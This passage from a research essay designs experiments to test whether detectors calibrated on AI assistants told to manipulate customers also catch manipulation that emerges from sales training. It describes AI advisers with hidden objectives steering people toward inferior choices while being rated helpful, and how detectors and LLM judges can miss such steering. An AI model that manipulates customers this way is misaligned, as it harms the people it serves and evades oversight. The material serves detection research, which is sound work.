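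Human readers can label the cases, but they disagree most about exploitation, which is the judgement that matters. When two people labelled 300 replies for Jiang and colleagues, their agreement was 0.90 on whether a reply pushed an option and 0.69 on whether it exploited the customer, where 1 is perfect. They agreed fully on 252 replies. The other 48 probably include some of the subtlest, so discarding them would make the test easier. It would be better to keep them and report how much the readers disagreed, as the psoriasis researchers planned to do after showing photographs of their cases to 12 dermatologists.

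A language model used as a judge can label far more replies than people can, but a detector trained on its labels may learn to miss the manipulation that the judge misses. A test that uses the same judge's labels can't reveal this. Human readers should at least check a sample of the replies that neither the judge nor the detector flagged.

We can check whether a model departs from its own neutral advice without having to define manipulation. For a sales-trained assistant, the neutral advice comes from a copy of the model saved before sales training. But as with the counts in Section 8, a departure may reflect better advice or honest argument rather than manipulation.

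Harm to the customer's choice is closest to what regulators care about. In a simulation, the developer knows what each customer needs, and can compare how many buy an unsuitable plan after talking to the assistant with how many do so after reading a plain price list. With real people, the same comparison requires a randomised experiment.

Asking customers whether they were happy with the advice is no substitute. Jiang and colleagues report that, in one of the experiments from Section 5, hidden objectives in AI advisers made participants' odds of choosing the inferior option five to eight times as high. The participants still rated the advisers as helpful.

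Harm is a poor label for a single reply, though, because a customer may ignore a manipulative remark or buy the wrong plan after fair advice. For emergent cases, the most defensible approach is to use harm and departure from neutral advice to show that an assistant steers customers, and then have people grade its individual replies. A developer testing a lie detector would also have to check what the model believes (see Section 7).

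### The experiment that would answer the question

A direct test would calibrate a detector on instructed cases and try it, unchanged, on steering that emerged from sales training. It has seven steps:

1. Write down exactly what the detector is for, such as checking single conversations at online shops. QUADAS-3, which replaced QUADAS-2 in February 2026, has a comparable step. Reviewers define an ideal trial before they assess any real one, according to the University of Bristol.
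2. Collect instructed cases and innocent conversations, including honest sales pitches, from one open model. Train the detector, set its threshold to flag 1% of the innocent conversations, and freeze both.
3. Train several copies of the same model on sales, with a prompt that asks only for helpful service. Train as many other copies on suitable sales, and keep an untrained copy.
4. Put the same new customers to every version. Include some who are anxious, short of money or unfamiliar with the product, in case the steering is selective.
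5. Check that the sales-trained copies sell more unsuitable plans than the untrained copy does. If they don't, there is no emergent steering to detect.
6. Remove the prompts, shuffle the replies, and have people grade each one for manipulation and severity without knowing which model wrote it or how the detector scored it.
7. Run the frozen detector, and compare its sensitivity to instructed and emergent cases within each level of severity. Report its false positive rate separately for the untrained copy and for the copies trained on suitable sales.

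If the sensitivities match at every level of subtlety, instructed cases are good reference cases after reweighting. If the detector catches 20% of subtle instructed replies but only 5% of equally subtle emergent ones, the cases differ in more than subtlety. Detecting that gap would take about 70 subtle replies from each source, by the formula in Section 8. Detecting a gap between 20% and 15% would take about 900 from each, so a small experiment could rule out a large gap but not a modest one.

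The untrained copy will also steer customers now and then, and some of the trained copies' steering would therefore have occurred without any sales training. If training adds new steering and leaves the old unchanged, the detector's sensitivity to the added part is:

sensitivity to added steering = (p₁s₁ − p₀s₀) / (p₁ − p₀)

Here p₁ is the share of the trained copy's replies that are manipulative, and s₁ is the share of those that the detector flags. p₀ and s₀ are the same figures for the untrained copy. Suppose 26% of the trained copy's replies are manipulative and the detector flags 40% of them, against 14% and 60% for the untrained copy. The detector's sensitivity to the added steering is then (0.104 − 0.084) / 0.12, or about 17%, whereas a developer who looked only at the trained copy would have reported 40%.

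A gap within severity levels could arise because the emergent cases lack an order or because training changed the model. Giving the sales-trained copies an order to manipulate as well would help to separate these causes:

| | No order | Order to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained copy | Occasional steering | Instructed cases |
| Sales-trained copy | Emergent cases | Both influences |

If restoring the instruction makes the detector work again, the detector was probably relying on the instruction or on the style it produces. For an activation probe, researchers can keep the style constant by feeding the model the same finished reply after each prompt and reading its internal state both times.

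The number of training runs matters as much as the number of replies. If one run produces a sales-trained copy that flatters and another produces one that disparages the cheaper plan, the detector may catch most of the first copy's steering and almost none of the second's. Testing 100 replies from each of five runs would reveal that difference, which would be missed by testing 500 replies from a single run.

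Several studies have carried out parts of this experiment. Jiang and colleagues did not train an assistant on sales, and El and Zou did not test a detector calibrated on instructed manipulators. Cooney and colleagues came closer in method, but their models learned to lie by imitating a prompted model rather than from a reward. Sheshadri and colleagues did not measure how well a detector flags single replies.

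Blind grading would probably be the most laborious part. If 3% of a sales-trained copy's replies contain subtle steering, people would have to read about 2,300 to find 70 cases.
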